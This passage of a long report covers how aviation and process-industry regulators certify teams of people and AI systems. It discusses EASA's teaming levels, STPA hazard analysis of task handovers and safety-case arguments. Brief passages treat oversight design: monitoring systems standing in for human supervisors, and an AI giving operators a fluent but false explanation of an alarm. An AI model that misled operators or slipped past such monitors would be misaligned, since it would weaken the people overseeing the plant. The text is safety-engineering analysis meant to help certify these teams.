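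Height and speed cannot be controlled entirely separately in flight, because lowering the nose makes an aircraft accelerate. A pilot who pitches down to descend faster gives the AI system more speed to remove. If the airbrakes are already fully out, the AI system cannot remove it, and the pilot has to raise the nose again. The pilot and the AI system have each kept to their own controls, but a limit on the AI system's task has changed how the pilot must do theirs. A distillation column has a similar link, because extra heating boils off liquid and lowers the level at the bottom. An operator controlling the heating would disturb an AI system's control of the level, and the AI system's corrections could disturb the operator's task in turn.

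During the descent, the pilot should not interfere with the throttles, but at Level 2 must be able to intervene in anything the AI system does. If the pilot pushes the throttles forward, the design has to treat this either as a temporary correction or as taking back the whole task of controlling speed. A pilot who intends a temporary correction but is given back the whole task may believe that the AI system is managing the speed when nobody is. The opposite error occurred on the Boeing 737 MAX, where the MCAS software took control again soon after the pilots had corrected it.

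### What EASA keeps fixed

This scheme keeps several conventional assumptions. Designers decide which tasks may be exchanged, each task has one holder at a time, and the person can still intervene. EASA also holds that the end user remains accountable for the operation throughout Level 2, and that Levels 1 and 2 do not affect existing accountability arrangements.

EASA's claim that accountability has not changed is easy to accept at 2A, where the person has full authority. It is harder to accept at 2B, where the person keeps all of the accountability but only part of the authority. The power to intervene is supposed to make up the difference, but it is of little use to someone like the operator who regained control of the heating twenty seconds before the alarm. The claim is reasonable as a statement of law, but showing what a person can fairly answer for requires evidence for each design.

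EASA also restricts how critical an AI function can be. For aircraft equipment, assurance level A applies when a failure could be catastrophic, B when it could be hazardous, C when it could be major and D when it could be minor. EASA will at first accept models trained on labelled examples only at level C or below, and models that find patterns in unlabelled data only at level D. There is little operating experience with either kind, and nobody has yet settled how an applicant could comply with some of the most demanding objectives, including one on generalisation, or how well a model performs on data it has not seen.

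In conventional equipment, a designer can sometimes use a lower assurance level for one item because an independent item backs it up. EASA does not allow that reduction for items inside the part of the system that contains the machine-learning model. It says it will revisit the restriction when it has more experience.

The cap on assurance levels is probably the strongest protection in the concept paper, but it depends on the manufacturer grading failures correctly. Boeing optimistically graded unintended MCAS operation as major, which corresponds to level C, where EASA would allow some machine learning. An applicant equally optimistic about its pilots could therefore use machine learning in a function that a correct grade would put above the cap.

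EASA requires the model to be frozen at approval, so it stays the same as the one the applicant tested, but the team can still change as operators gain and lose skill. At 2B, operators may settle into patterns that the test crews rarely used. EASA also wants operators to be able to tailor a collaborative system to their needs. With a frozen model, they would presumably have to do so through settings already covered by the applicant's evidence.

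### What a collaborative system must be able to do

An applicant first lists the people who will use the AI system, their responsibilities, their assumed training and skill, and whether they will cooperate or collaborate with the system. The applicant then writes a concept of operations, which describes how the team will work, including scenarios in which the AI system does not perform properly. EASA expects end-user representatives to take part in design, testing and approval.

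The human-factors objectives for collaboration, numbered HF-01 to HF-09, begin with the team's understanding of the situation. The AI system should form its own representation of the aircraft, the surroundings and the person's state. It should help the person understand the situation, and the two should be able to exchange information. Their shared understanding should reflect the person's view, and the AI system should be able to revise its own representation at the person's request. This is useful when the person knows something the sensors do not show. For example, an operator might tell the AI system that technicians are working on a level gauge and that its readings are unreliable.

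Another objective requires the AI system to detect the operator's poor decisions when time is short. This can conflict with revising its picture of the situation at the operator's request. If the operator is wrong about the gauge and the system accepts the correction, it discards the evidence it needs to recognise the operator's next mistake. The applicant would probably have to design the system to keep the original readings and continue comparing them with the operator's account.

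Several objectives concern disagreement. When a procedure requires a second opinion on one of the AI system's decisions, the system should ask the person to check it, as crews do today under the "two man rule". When the person is busy and has fixed on a poor plan, the system should propose a better one and make its reasons available, for example by comparing two routes by time, distance and workload. The person can reject the proposal, and the system must be able to act on the rejection.

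In abnormal situations, the AI system should identify the problem and its cause, propose a response and explain the consequences. EASA gives the example of an AI system that issues clearances to aircraft by radio. If the transmitter fails, the system should detect the failure and recognise that no aircraft is receiving its messages. The right response may be to withdraw the system from service, in which case it should tell the controller what help will be lost. The controller then has to take back the work while already dealing with a failure.

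Under HF-09, the AI system should be able to change how tasks are allocated, or accept such a change. A pilot might give it the radio for the rest of the flight, or ask it to perform a single check while the pilot is talking to a controller. The pilot and the AI system should each know how well the other understands the situation. EASA notes that airlines currently set the roles of pilot flying and pilot monitoring through their own policies, whereas the roles in a collaborative system will be defined during development.

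Of the nine objectives, HF-09 is the most important for certifying a joint team and one of the least developed. It sets no minimum warning before a task returns to the person, no test of whether the person is ready, and no rule for what happens if they do not respond. EASA says only that it foresees requirements on task sharing. It also acknowledges that these teams are too complex for anyone to fully understand today, and that current technology may not meet some of its objectives.

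The way team members talk to each other also affects handovers. Ordinary spoken language is flexible and needs no special training, but it leaves more room for misunderstanding and can make people expect too much of a system because it sounds human. If a system uses ordinary speech, EASA therefore wants it to detect when the person has misunderstood it, resolve the misunderstanding and give information about its limits. The alternative is a procedural language with a small vocabulary and fixed word order, like radio calls between pilots and controllers. This makes errors easier to detect, though people have to remember the commands. A procedural language seems better for handovers, because pilots already use set phrases to exchange control and the most important thing to establish is who has the task.

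HF-01 to HF-09 all describe abilities that the AI system should have, and none sets a standard for how well the person and the AI system perform together. An applicant could build a system that shares information, argues for its proposals and offers to take over tasks, yet distracts pilots so much that they fly better without it. Meeting the nine objectives would be evidence about the equipment's design, but the authority would need other evidence that the team works.

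### From guidance to rules

EASA began to turn its guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes the notice as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics among the notice's subjects. The notice covers assistance (Level 1) and human-AI teaming (Level 2), but not advanced automation.

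The notice sets out a general framework, which a second proposal will apply to the rules for particular parts of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations reports that the second proposal is planned for 2026. On 10 September 2026, AVweb still described it as a future step, although comments on the notice had closed in March. The second proposal may matter more for joint teams because the rules it covers contain the detailed requirements for air operations, crew training and air traffic control.

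EASA expected industry standards to supply some of the missing methods. The main one is a joint document from the American standards body SAE (ARP6983) and its European counterpart EUROCAE (ED-324). It was still unfinished when EASA issued the concept paper in March 2024.

The proposed third issue of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, the technique behind the ENEOS distillation controller. EASA says the end user at Level 3 may be somewhere else during the operation or not present at all. A new Level 0 covers AI that processes information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision.

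An unsigned blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two forms of oversight that the draft introduces for Level 3. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" monitors in place of a person. The post also says that the draft allows ready-made models such as large language models, with strict limits on how critical their function can be, and that it would allow credit for a net safety benefit and for experience gained in shadow operation.

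A remote supervisor who steps in only when alerted cannot catch a failure that the system does not detect, and may need time after an alert to work out what has happened. Bainbridge described the same difficulty for process operators, and distance makes it worse.

Delegated oversight avoids relying on a tired or distracted person, but it adds a second machine that somebody has to certify. If both machines learned from similar data, they might fail in the same conditions. According to the blog post, EASA designed both forms to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, but that article calls for effective oversight by natural persons while a high-risk system is in use, so somebody would presumably have to supervise the monitoring computer. EASA may have some room to interpret this requirement, because Article 108 requires future aviation rules only to take the Act's requirements into account.

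EASA also has not settled who would be accountable at Level 3. In its paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific authorities in September 2026, EASA suggests that regulators ask applicants in early discussions who remains responsible for a decision or action under advanced automation, but it does not offer an answer.

### Objections to the AI teammate

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, wants humans to remain the sole decision-makers. The case for this is largely that a captain is responsible for the whole flight and cannot easily take responsibility for a decision that a machine made independently. A captain can also question a first officer whose decision seems odd and judge the reply from years of shared training, whereas an AI system's explanation may sound as convincing when it is wrong as when it is right.

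In EASA's terms, the association's position would permit Level 1 and the part of 2A in which the pilot decides and the AI system carries out the decision. It would exclude an AI system that chose between landing and going around, even if the pilot could overrule it, and it would exclude 2B entirely. Some developers already work within this limit. FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in a competition at EASA's AI conference in September 2026, helps crews organise information and compare options. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, said that "the pilot remains the decision-maker", AVweb reported.

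Decisions are hard to distinguish from adjustments. An AI system that controls speed in a descent must repeatedly choose between the throttles and the airbrakes, and most people would call these choices adjustments. Conventional autopilots make adjustments all the time, and the flight controls on modern Airbus aircraft can block a pilot's command that would stall the aircraft. Pilots accept this partly because engineers wrote the rules and crews can learn them. The association's position is therefore most persuasive where a learned system has to weigh one goal against another and the pilot cannot predict which it will choose, and less persuasive as an argument against letting an AI system hold a target that the pilot has set.

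The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objects more to the language of teamwork than to any level of automation. Its 2024 Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance treats AI systems as tools and warns against personifying them. The main concern is that people who speak of a machine as a colleague may assign it duties that only a person or a company can hold, which would obscure the manufacturer's responsibility for its product. The roadmap also separates AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn in service, which resembles EASA's requirement for a frozen model.

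EASA uses the term "situation representation" for an AI system, explicitly to avoid personification, and reserves "situation awareness" for people except where it discusses what the two share. Yet the same chapter predicts that AI systems "will soon become teammates". The choice of words matters when an applicant claims safety credit. EASA took the rule that two people must agree as its model for having the AI system request a check. That rule works because both people are trained to judge the decision. An applicant who calls the AI system a teammate might be tempted to claim the same benefit without showing that the check works equally well. Calling it a tool would discourage that claim, but an assessor would still need a way to evaluate a task that passes back and forth between a person and the AI system.

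Researchers in SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management, have concentrated on the certification process. Lanzi and colleagues (2024) want to join technical and human-factors certification. When the two are separate, engineers can assume a capable user, and human-factors specialists can assume equipment that behaves as described. In a team of people and AI, each assumption depends on the other. A later handover may look safer in the equipment's performance figures but be worse for the operator, and neither group would see the whole effect. The 737 MAX supports their argument, since separate groups at the FAA each had only part of the information about MCAS.

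If the two were joined, retraining a model could reopen the human-factors evidence, and a change in crew training could reopen the technical evidence. Small companies might delay useful improvements to avoid the expense. A reasonable compromise would be to keep separate specialists but require both groups to accept a single argument about the exchanged tasks.

EASA has partly merged the technical and human-factors assessments by requiring one applicant to meet both sets of objectives together. A full merger would be easiest in air traffic control, where the authority already approves changes to people, procedures and equipment as a whole, and the service provider employs the controllers who will use the system. It would be harder for an aircraft manufacturer, which may sell the same cockpit to fifty airlines, each with its own training and procedures, and cannot present any one of their crews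 as the team to be certified.

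## How are hazards found when tasks can change hands?

Someone first has to work out what could go wrong, whether an authority merges its technical and human-factors assessments or keeps them separate. Engineers have traditionally looked for things that break. In failure mode and effects analysis, they list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects of each failure. In a fault tree, they start with an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Both methods work well for equipment such as pumps and relays, but they are less useful when an alarm goes unanswered because the operator and the AI system each left it to the other.

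### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw. The crew expected a crosswind, so they touched down on one main wheel first. The designers had locked reverse thrust until both main landing gear legs carried enough weight, so that it could not deploy in the air. A similar lock held back the spoilers, the wing panels that press an aircraft onto its wheels. The second leg touched down about nine seconds after the first, and by then the aircraft had used more than half the runway. It ran off the end, and two people died. The locks had worked as specified. Airbus later lowered the weight threshold from 6.3 tonnes to 2 tonnes.

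In the *STPA Handbook* (2018), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson and her coauthor John Thomas attribute accidents like this to unsafe interactions between components, which can occur even when no component has failed. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists some sources of these interactions: software logic, bad timing, wrong assumptions between parts of a system, and poor coordination between people and automation. *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* (2014), an MIT thesis, examined three driver-assistance systems that were to share one car and found conflicts among them that would have kept them from working on the road.

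Fault trees and failure mode analysis originated in work on physical parts and statistical quality control. In *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) point out that these methods had known limits for software and human factors before AI, and that machine learning may make those limits worse. They add that no AI system is safe in itself, because its effect on safety depends on the other equipment, the people, their procedures and the conditions at the time.

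### Starting with the whole system

ONR, the British nuclear regulator, has published similar advice from the consultancy Adelard. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) recommends examining the entire "AI-modulated system", including the people and equipment around the AI component, before focusing hazard analysis on the component. The advice is addressed to ONR and does not bind licence holders.

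Adelard's reason is that developers seldom fully specify how an AI component should behave, and that its decision-making is opaque. A pump that delivers half its rated flow has clearly failed, but it is harder to say when a model that ranks alarms has failed, because nobody wrote down the correct ranking for every combination of alarms.

Starting with the whole system partly solves this problem. On the hypothetical distillation unit, analysts could begin with the hazard of a column overfilling, then work out which actions by the operators, the AI system and the ordinary controllers could cause or prevent it. They would then have a testable requirement for what the AI system must do about liquid level.

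The component still needs its own analysis afterwards. A language-model agent might give an operator a fluent but false explanation of an alarm, and an analyst who knows nothing about language models might not anticipate this. Adelard also expects that operators may have to recognise an AI system's "pathologies" as they emerge. Analysts can't judge whether operators could do this until they know what the pathologies look like, so they will probably need to return to the whole-system analysis after studying the component.

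### How STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for this kind of top-down analysis. It treats safety as a problem of control and has four steps.

Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or a release of flammable liquid. They then identify hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. On the distillation unit, one hazard is a liquid level high enough for liquid to escape through the vapour line at the top of the column. Analysts turn each hazard into a safety constraint, which here is that the level must stay below that height.

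The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the process, with commands running down and feedback running up. On the distillation unit, the operators and the AI system both send setpoints to the ordinary controllers, which move the valves, and the gauges send readings back. Each controller has a process model, a representation of the current state of the process. An operator's process model is what they believe about the column, while the AI system's comes from its inputs and training.

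In the third step, analysts look for unsafe control actions. As *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains, an action is not unsafe in itself but becomes unsafe in a particular context. Analysts check four possibilities for each action. For the command to increase the flow out of the bottom of the column, they would be:

- Nobody gives the command when the level is too high.
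- Someone gives it when the level is already low.
- Someone gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The extra flow stops too soon or continues too long.

Finally, analysts look for loss scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen. They also consider how a correct command could fail to take effect, for example because a valve sticks.

*Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) applies STPA to one operator supervising several drones. In one unsafe action, the operator approves a plan too late, when it no longer serves the mission. A possible cause is that the software updates the plan so often that the operator never finishes reviewing it. A failure analysis could easily miss this, because frequent updates by the software and careful review by the operator both look desirable.

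STPA does not estimate how likely a scenario is, so an applicant who has to meet a numerical risk target also needs other methods. It relies on analysts to think of the relevant contexts and gives them no way to know when the list is complete. The same difficulty remains with automated checking. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025) describes research at Iowa State University on software that checks a design model against safety requirements. The researchers concluded that if the model omits a dangerous scenario, engineers cannot rely on the results to show that the system is safe.

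### Extending STPA to teams

Ordinary STPA can include several controllers in one diagram, but it assigns each unsafe action to a single controller. An operator's decision not to respond to an alarm may be safe if the AI system is handling the alarm and dangerous if it isn't. An analyst could record this dependence as context, but would have to think of it first.

*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) provides the basis for an extension called STPA-Teaming and defines nine features of collaborative control that an analysis should cover. These include the transfer of authority, shared authority over the same action, and cognitive alignment, which is how well the controllers' process models agree. Others concern changes during operation in who leads, who belongs to the team and who can communicate with whom.

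They then classified 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature. Systems not yet in service tended to have more of these features than systems already in use. The researchers caution that their sample does not represent all aerospace systems, so the comparison is mainly evidence of what designers hope to build.

Analysts use STPA-Teaming to look for unsafe combinations of control actions. If two controllers can each give two commands, each of the four commands may or may not be given, so there are 2^4 = 16 combinations. For timing, analysts compare when one controller starts or stops an action with when the other starts or stops a different one. This gives eight orderings, such as the first controller stopping before the second has started.

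The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. With two operators, an AI system and four commands open to all of them, there are 2^12 = 4,096 combinations, even ignoring timing. Kopeikin and colleagues developed an algorithm that groups similar combinations and automates part of the search. For example, an analyst can first ask whether it is dangerous if no team member increases the outflow, then distinguish between team members only where the difference matters.

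The analyst then looks for causes, first inside each controller and then in the nine features of collaboration. This part is less automatic. Neogi and colleagues say that analysts currently rely on rules of thumb to find new scenarios and would benefit from a standard diagram of the collaborative relationships.

In his doctoral thesis, Kopeikin (2024) tested STPA-Teaming on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The test revealed causes of unsafe control that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had not found. The method is designed to find gaps, where nobody has authority over a task, and overlaps, where two controllers do. It also covers faulty transfers of authority, and mismatches where one controller can act but another is responsible for the outcome.

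Kopeikin's result is encouraging, but a second analysis of almost any system will find something the first one missed, especially if the analyst invented the method. A fairer test would give separate teams equal time with each method. Bishop also used STPA-Teaming in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (2024) and found coordination flaws as well as component failures. Leveson supervised both theses, so independent evidence would help.

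Research at Pennsylvania State University suggests that mismatches between authority and responsibility deserve attention. The responsible member has the extra task of monitoring the one with authority. Neogi and colleagues describe a simulated day of 60 drone delivery flights in which one drone had a weakening battery. The researchers tried several forms of monitoring, but none detected the problem perfectly. Accuracy depended on who had which information and when they checked, and monitoring added to the workload. Missing a check usually has no visible consequence when all is well, so a team under pressure can stop checking without noticing.

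### What team members need from each other

Unlike STPA-Teaming, which starts with hazards, interdependence analysis starts with the work and identifies what each team member needs from the others to do it. Matthew Johnson and colleagues introduced the method in "Coactive Design" (2014), a paper on designing robots to work with people.

A designer divides a job into tasks and lists the abilities each task requires. For each team member who might perform a task, the designer records whether that member can do it alone, can do it but not always reliably, can only contribute, or cannot do it. The designer separately grades the support other members could give, which may be essential or may only make the work faster or more reliable.

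The designer then works out what the members must be able to observe, predict and direct. Observability means members can see the relevant parts of each other's status and knowledge. Predictability means they can anticipate each other's actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means they can influence each other's behaviour, for example with an instruction or a warning.

Suppose the AI system on the distillation unit ranks alarms well on its own, except when technicians are working on a gauge. An operator who knows about the maintenance can make the ranking more reliable, but only if the operator can see which readings the AI system used, predict how it will treat a doubtful one, and tell it to disregard the gauge. When the operator is ranking the alarms, the AI system can help by comparing the doubtful gauge with other measurements, but it must receive the operator's latest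 changes to do this properly.

Drake (2022) used interdependence analysis alongside simulation to study a crewed aircraft, a drone launched from it and a ground station. Interdependence analysis is a design method, and its grades are judgements that may be untested. It is useful for hazard analysis because each item a team member must observe, predict or direct is a link that could be missing or out of date. Analysts can add these links to the STPA diagram and ask what would happen without them.

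### An alarm handover at shift change

On the distillation unit, the AI system has been handling alarms overnight, ranking them and making small corrections to setpoints. A change of feed at 6:15 will take the column outside the conditions approved for this task, so at 5:50 the AI system offers alarm handling back to the operators. The day shift is arriving, and the night operator at the console is briefing a colleague.

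A high-level alarm then sounds, and someone needs to increase the flow out of the bottom of the column. The AI system and whichever operator is at the console can both give the command, so there are four possibilities: the AI system gives it, the operator gives it, both do, or neither does. Both might give it if the operator starts before the AI system stops, and it might not be given at all if the AI system stops first.

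The third hazard is harder to find because it occurs in a combination that looks correct. Only the operator is in charge of alarms, as intended, but the operator has outdated information. The analyst finds this hazard by comparing the operator's process model with the AI system's.

| Hazard | How it could happen | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Both act | The AI system is already increasing the outflow when the operator does the same. The column drains too far and the pump runs dry, which could damage its seal and cause a leak. | Only the recorded holder of alarm handling may send alarm corrections, and any correction by an operator makes that operator the holder at once. |
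| Neither acts | The AI system gives up the task as soon as it sends the offer. Each operator thinks the other has accepted, and the level keeps rising. | The AI system must keep the task until a named operator accepts it. If nobody accepts within a set time, the unit must move to a safe holding state. |
| One acts on outdated information | The 5:50 summary says that technicians are working on the level gauge. They finish at 5:55, but at 6:05 the day operator dismisses a genuine alarm as a maintenance fault. | An operator may accept the task only with a summary that includes every relevant change to alarms, gauges and setpoints up to that moment. |

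Shift changes are already dangerous without AI. In March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower during start-up, causing an explosion that killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board found that poor communication between shifts was one of the causes.

Each constraint creates further problems to analyse. The AI system must keep the task until someone accepts it, but this offers little protection if the system is returning the task because it has lost a vital sensor. The time allowed for acceptance must therefore be short enough for the column to reach its holding state safely with nobody handling alarms. If every change reopens the summary, an operator facing a burst of alarms might never finish accepting the task, like the drone operator with the constantly changing plan. The designers would therefore have to decide which changes are important enough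 to interrupt an acceptance.

The software that records who currently holds each task is also a new part of the control structure. If it shows the wrong name, it could block the AI system while the operators believe the AI system is working. Analysts would have to repeat the four steps for this software before the constraints could support a safety case.

### Limiting the number of cases

This analysis covered one handover of one task. Ten exchangeable tasks can be allocated in 2^10 = 1,024 ways. In each allocation, any one of the ten tasks could change hands, which gives 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 possible handovers, half to the AI system and half from it. Checking each handover for the three hazards above would require 30,720 checks.

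Many of these cases will be similar. Suppose a handover of the heating is affected only by who controls the level and who handles alarms. There are four ways to allocate those two tasks and two directions for the handover, which makes eight cases. If every task depended on only two others, the total would be 80. But somebody has to justify leaving the other tasks out, and the analysis is supposed to find connections that nobody suspects.

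Designers can also forbid some patterns. van Tuijn and colleagues describe team design patterns, which are templates for the roles in a team, and related templates for how tasks and authority shift over time. A designer could use templates like these to define a few permitted modes. For ten tasks, some possible limits would have these effects:

| Limit | Patterns | Handovers | Cost in flexibility |
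|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 10,240 | None |
| Two tasks always stay with the operator | 256 | 2,048 | The operator gets no relief from those tasks |
| The AI system holds no more than three tasks | 176 | 920 | A busy operator may be unable to pass on a fourth |
| Tasks move in three fixed groups | 8 | 24 | Taking back one task means taking back its whole group |
| Only four named modes, with any switch between them allowed | 4 | 12 | A single switch may move many tasks at once |

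Fixed groups or named modes leave fewer handovers to analyse, but they are not necessarily safer, because each handover gives the receiving operator more to absorb. Limiting how many tasks the AI system may hold keeps handovers small, but it also stops the system from taking on more when operators most need help. Limits on when handovers can happen can also be useful. The distillation unit could ban routine handovers for 15 minutes either side of a shift change. This would have prevented the 5:50 offer, but someone would have had to reschedule either the offer or the feed change.

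People sometimes need freedom to depart from the plan. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a potential catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of the incidents, and more than 45% of those involved a malfunction with no checklist or procedure. A strict set of modes could prevent an operator from dividing the work in the one way that suits an unexpected fault.

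It therefore seems sensible to restrict routine handovers, especially those the AI system initiates, while always letting an operator take back any task. But this exception brings back many of the patterns that the restrictions removed. If the operator starts with every task, the AI system could accept tasks in a few approved groups, and the operator could then take them back one at a time in any order. The analysts would have to cover those patterns too, or show that an operator can safely take back the whole job at once.

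## What must a safety case for the whole team argue?

A hazard analysis produces a list of constraints, such as the rule that the AI system keeps a task until a named operator accepts it. In its safety case, the company must convince the authority that these constraints are enough and that the people and equipment will keep to them. It must set out its reasons so that an assessor can find and question any doubtful step.

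### Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. Its main elements are:

- A goal is a claim, which must be either true or false. An example is "the column will not overfill".
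- A strategy explains how smaller claims support a larger one. Engineers might divide the claim about overfilling into one claim for each cause that the hazard analysis found.
- A solution is a reference to evidence, such as a test report on the level gauge.
- Context defines what the claim covers, such as which column, which feeds and which version of the AI system.
- An assumption is something the engineers rely on without proving it in this argument, such as a steady supply of cooling water.

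Solid arrows run from each claim to whatever supports it, and hollow arrows connect it to its context and assumptions. A small diamond marks a claim that still needs support.

Writers can easily leave out the reasoning that links evidence to a claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related scheme called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, in which the argument is a rule that provides this link. If the level gauge was accurate in twenty tests, for example, that does not show that the column will not overfill. The safety case must also explain that the gauge triggers an alarm, that an operator or the AI system responds, and that the response works in time.

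The safety argument no longer applies if the plant takes a feed outside the stated context. If an assumption is false, the argument still applies but loses part of its support. In a joint team's safety case, "an operator is available" should be a claim with its own evidence, but it can easily end up as an assumption.

### Three methods from York

The York researchers have also produced three methods for arguing that AI is safe, which Habli and colleagues describe. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers a single model, and SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the system that contains it. The BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) combines both with a wider ethical argument.

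| Method | What it covers | Main claim | Where the person appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | A machine-learning model built for one purpose | The model meets the safety requirements that the wider system places on it | Mostly as a developer or expert who supplies evidence |
| SACE | The autonomous system in its setting | The system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life | As a safeguard, and as part of the setting |
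| BIG | The wider social and technical system | Benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly shared | As someone the system affects, who must also be free to challenge it |

Engineers using AMLAS work through six stages: the model's role, its safety requirements, its data, its training, its verification and its deployment. In one example, researchers trained a model to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden large change in dose can be dangerous. The first model recommended such a change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers then penalised these changes during training and altered the model's inputs, which reduced the figure to 8%.

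Whether 8% is acceptable depends on who acts on the recommendation. A doctor who reviews each dose can reject a dangerous one, but if the model controlled the pump directly, there might be nobody to catch it. Engineers using AMLAS take the model's safety requirements from the analysis of the wider system. In a joint team, those requirements could differ between allocation patterns, so they would have to verify the model against each set or against the strictest.

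With SACE, engineers argue that the system is safe both within its operating context and when it leaves that context. Human oversight is one possible safeguard, alongside backup equipment and monitoring. Habli and colleagues also want engineers to consider staffing levels and whether people rely on the AI too much or too little. But the AI system in a joint team can leave its approved conditions while the operators remain within theirs, as happens when the feed changes at 6:15 on the hypothetical distillation unit. The argument therefore needs a separate operational domain for each task the AI system may hold.

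In BIG, the ethical argument is at the top. Engineers must rule out unacceptable combinations of roles, such as a group that bears a system's risks and gets none of its benefits. An assessor could apply a similar test to an operator who would take the blame for a task they had received seconds earlier. Habli and colleagues also warn that staff cannot oversee an AI system properly if they do not feel safe disagreeing with it.

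None of the examples in Habli and colleagues' paper involves a task passing between a person and an AI system during operation. The closest concerns infusions in intensive care. Nurses are supposed to have a written prescription before starting one, but in an emergency they may start when a doctor tells them to, and the doctor writes the prescription later. An AI system that required the prescription first would remove this flexibility. The example is a good reason to study how people divide their work in practice, but it gives no pattern for arguing that a handover to a machine is safe. Habli and colleagues say the field urgently needs case studies.

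### An argument for the distillation unit

The following argument is an original illustration that no company has used and no regulator has reviewed. Its top claim is that the two operators and the AI system together control the distillation unit with acceptable safety. The context includes the allocation scheme, the permitted feeds, the number of staff and the version of the AI system. The automatic shutdown has its own safety case, so the team argument assumes it works.

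Five smaller claims support the top claim:

| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Every permitted allocation pattern is safe | Hazard analysis and simulator runs for each pattern | Analysts may treat two patterns as equivalent when they are not |
| Every permitted handover is safe | Timed simulator trials and records of handovers in service | An operator may accept a task without understanding the state of the column |
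| Each member is competent for every task it may hold | Operators' assessments and hours of manual control, and an AMLAS argument for each of the AI system's tasks | Skills fade, and a retrained model may behave differently |
| Losing an operator or the AI system leads to a safe state | Tests that disconnect the AI system or leave its offers unanswered | A member may fail without appearing to |
| The team detects departures from these conditions in time | Monitoring of feed, staffing, software version and task holders, with tests that introduce departures | Monitors detect only what somebody thought to measure |

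The handover claim is probably the weakest, because the usual evidence of a successful handover is that an operator pressed a button to accept it. An operator who is busy briefing a colleague may press the button just to clear the request. The AI system can supply an up-to-date summary, but it can't make anyone read it. Engineers can easily measure how quickly operators accept a task, but not how well they understand it.

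The tests for losing a member should include losses that are hard to notice. A frozen AI system may continue to display its last readings. An operator may be at the console but fully occupied with another alarm. In either case, the rest of the team may believe someone is looking after the column.

An assessor also needs to know why these five claims are enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, ask engineers to write that reason down as a "side-claim". Here, the side-claim would be that the team is always in a permitted pattern, in a permitted handover or on its way to a safe state. Writing this down reveals a gap in the five claims, which cover the loss of only one member. A power cut could stop the AI system and call both operators away at the same time. The company would have to add a claim about losing several members at once, or show that the automatic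 shutdown can handle this alone.

### Joining separate safety cases

The evidence for these claims comes from different groups. The supplier knows how the AI system works, the training department knows what the operators can do, and the plant's managers decide who is on shift. All three could produce convincing safety cases and still leave a hazard that none of them had examined.

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe this problem at the US Department of Defense in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. Security testers might check a robot's software for familiar weaknesses while a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Both might miss that an attacker could use misleading sensor data to make the robot move dangerously. Kapusta and colleagues propose a single argument that the existing safety, security and ethics documents would fit into.

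A joint team could keep its separate cases if the writers of each one stated what they assume about the others and what they guarantee in return. These links are also an illustration, with invented figures:

| Safety case | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment, from the supplier | A qualified operator is free to accept a task within one minute | The AI system gives one minute's warning before it returns a task, and keeps control for that minute |
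| Competence, from the training department | The simulator behaves like the real unit, and operators get enough manual practice | A qualified operator who accepts a task can correct the column within two minutes |
| Operation, from the plant's managers | The AI system and the operators perform as the other two cases guarantee | A qualified operator is always free to accept a task within one minute |

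An assessor can then check that someone guarantees each assumption. In this example, nobody guarantees the training department's two assumptions. The supplier would have to show that the simulator matches the unit, and the managers would have to schedule the manual practice.

Guarantees can also be circular. The managers might leave one operator at the console because the AI system handles most alarms, while the supplier lets the AI system handle them because an operator is available. One of these guarantees needs evidence that does not depend on the other, such as a trial of the operators' workload with the AI system switched off.

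Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on a large language model that another company maintains and may update outside the user's control. The supplier's guarantee should therefore specify the model version it covers and lapse when the model changes.

### One false guarantee

Suppose the managers guarantee that an operator is available because the roster always includes two. If one operator goes outside one night to inspect a pump while the other is on the phone about a leak on a neighbouring unit, neither is available even though both are on shift.

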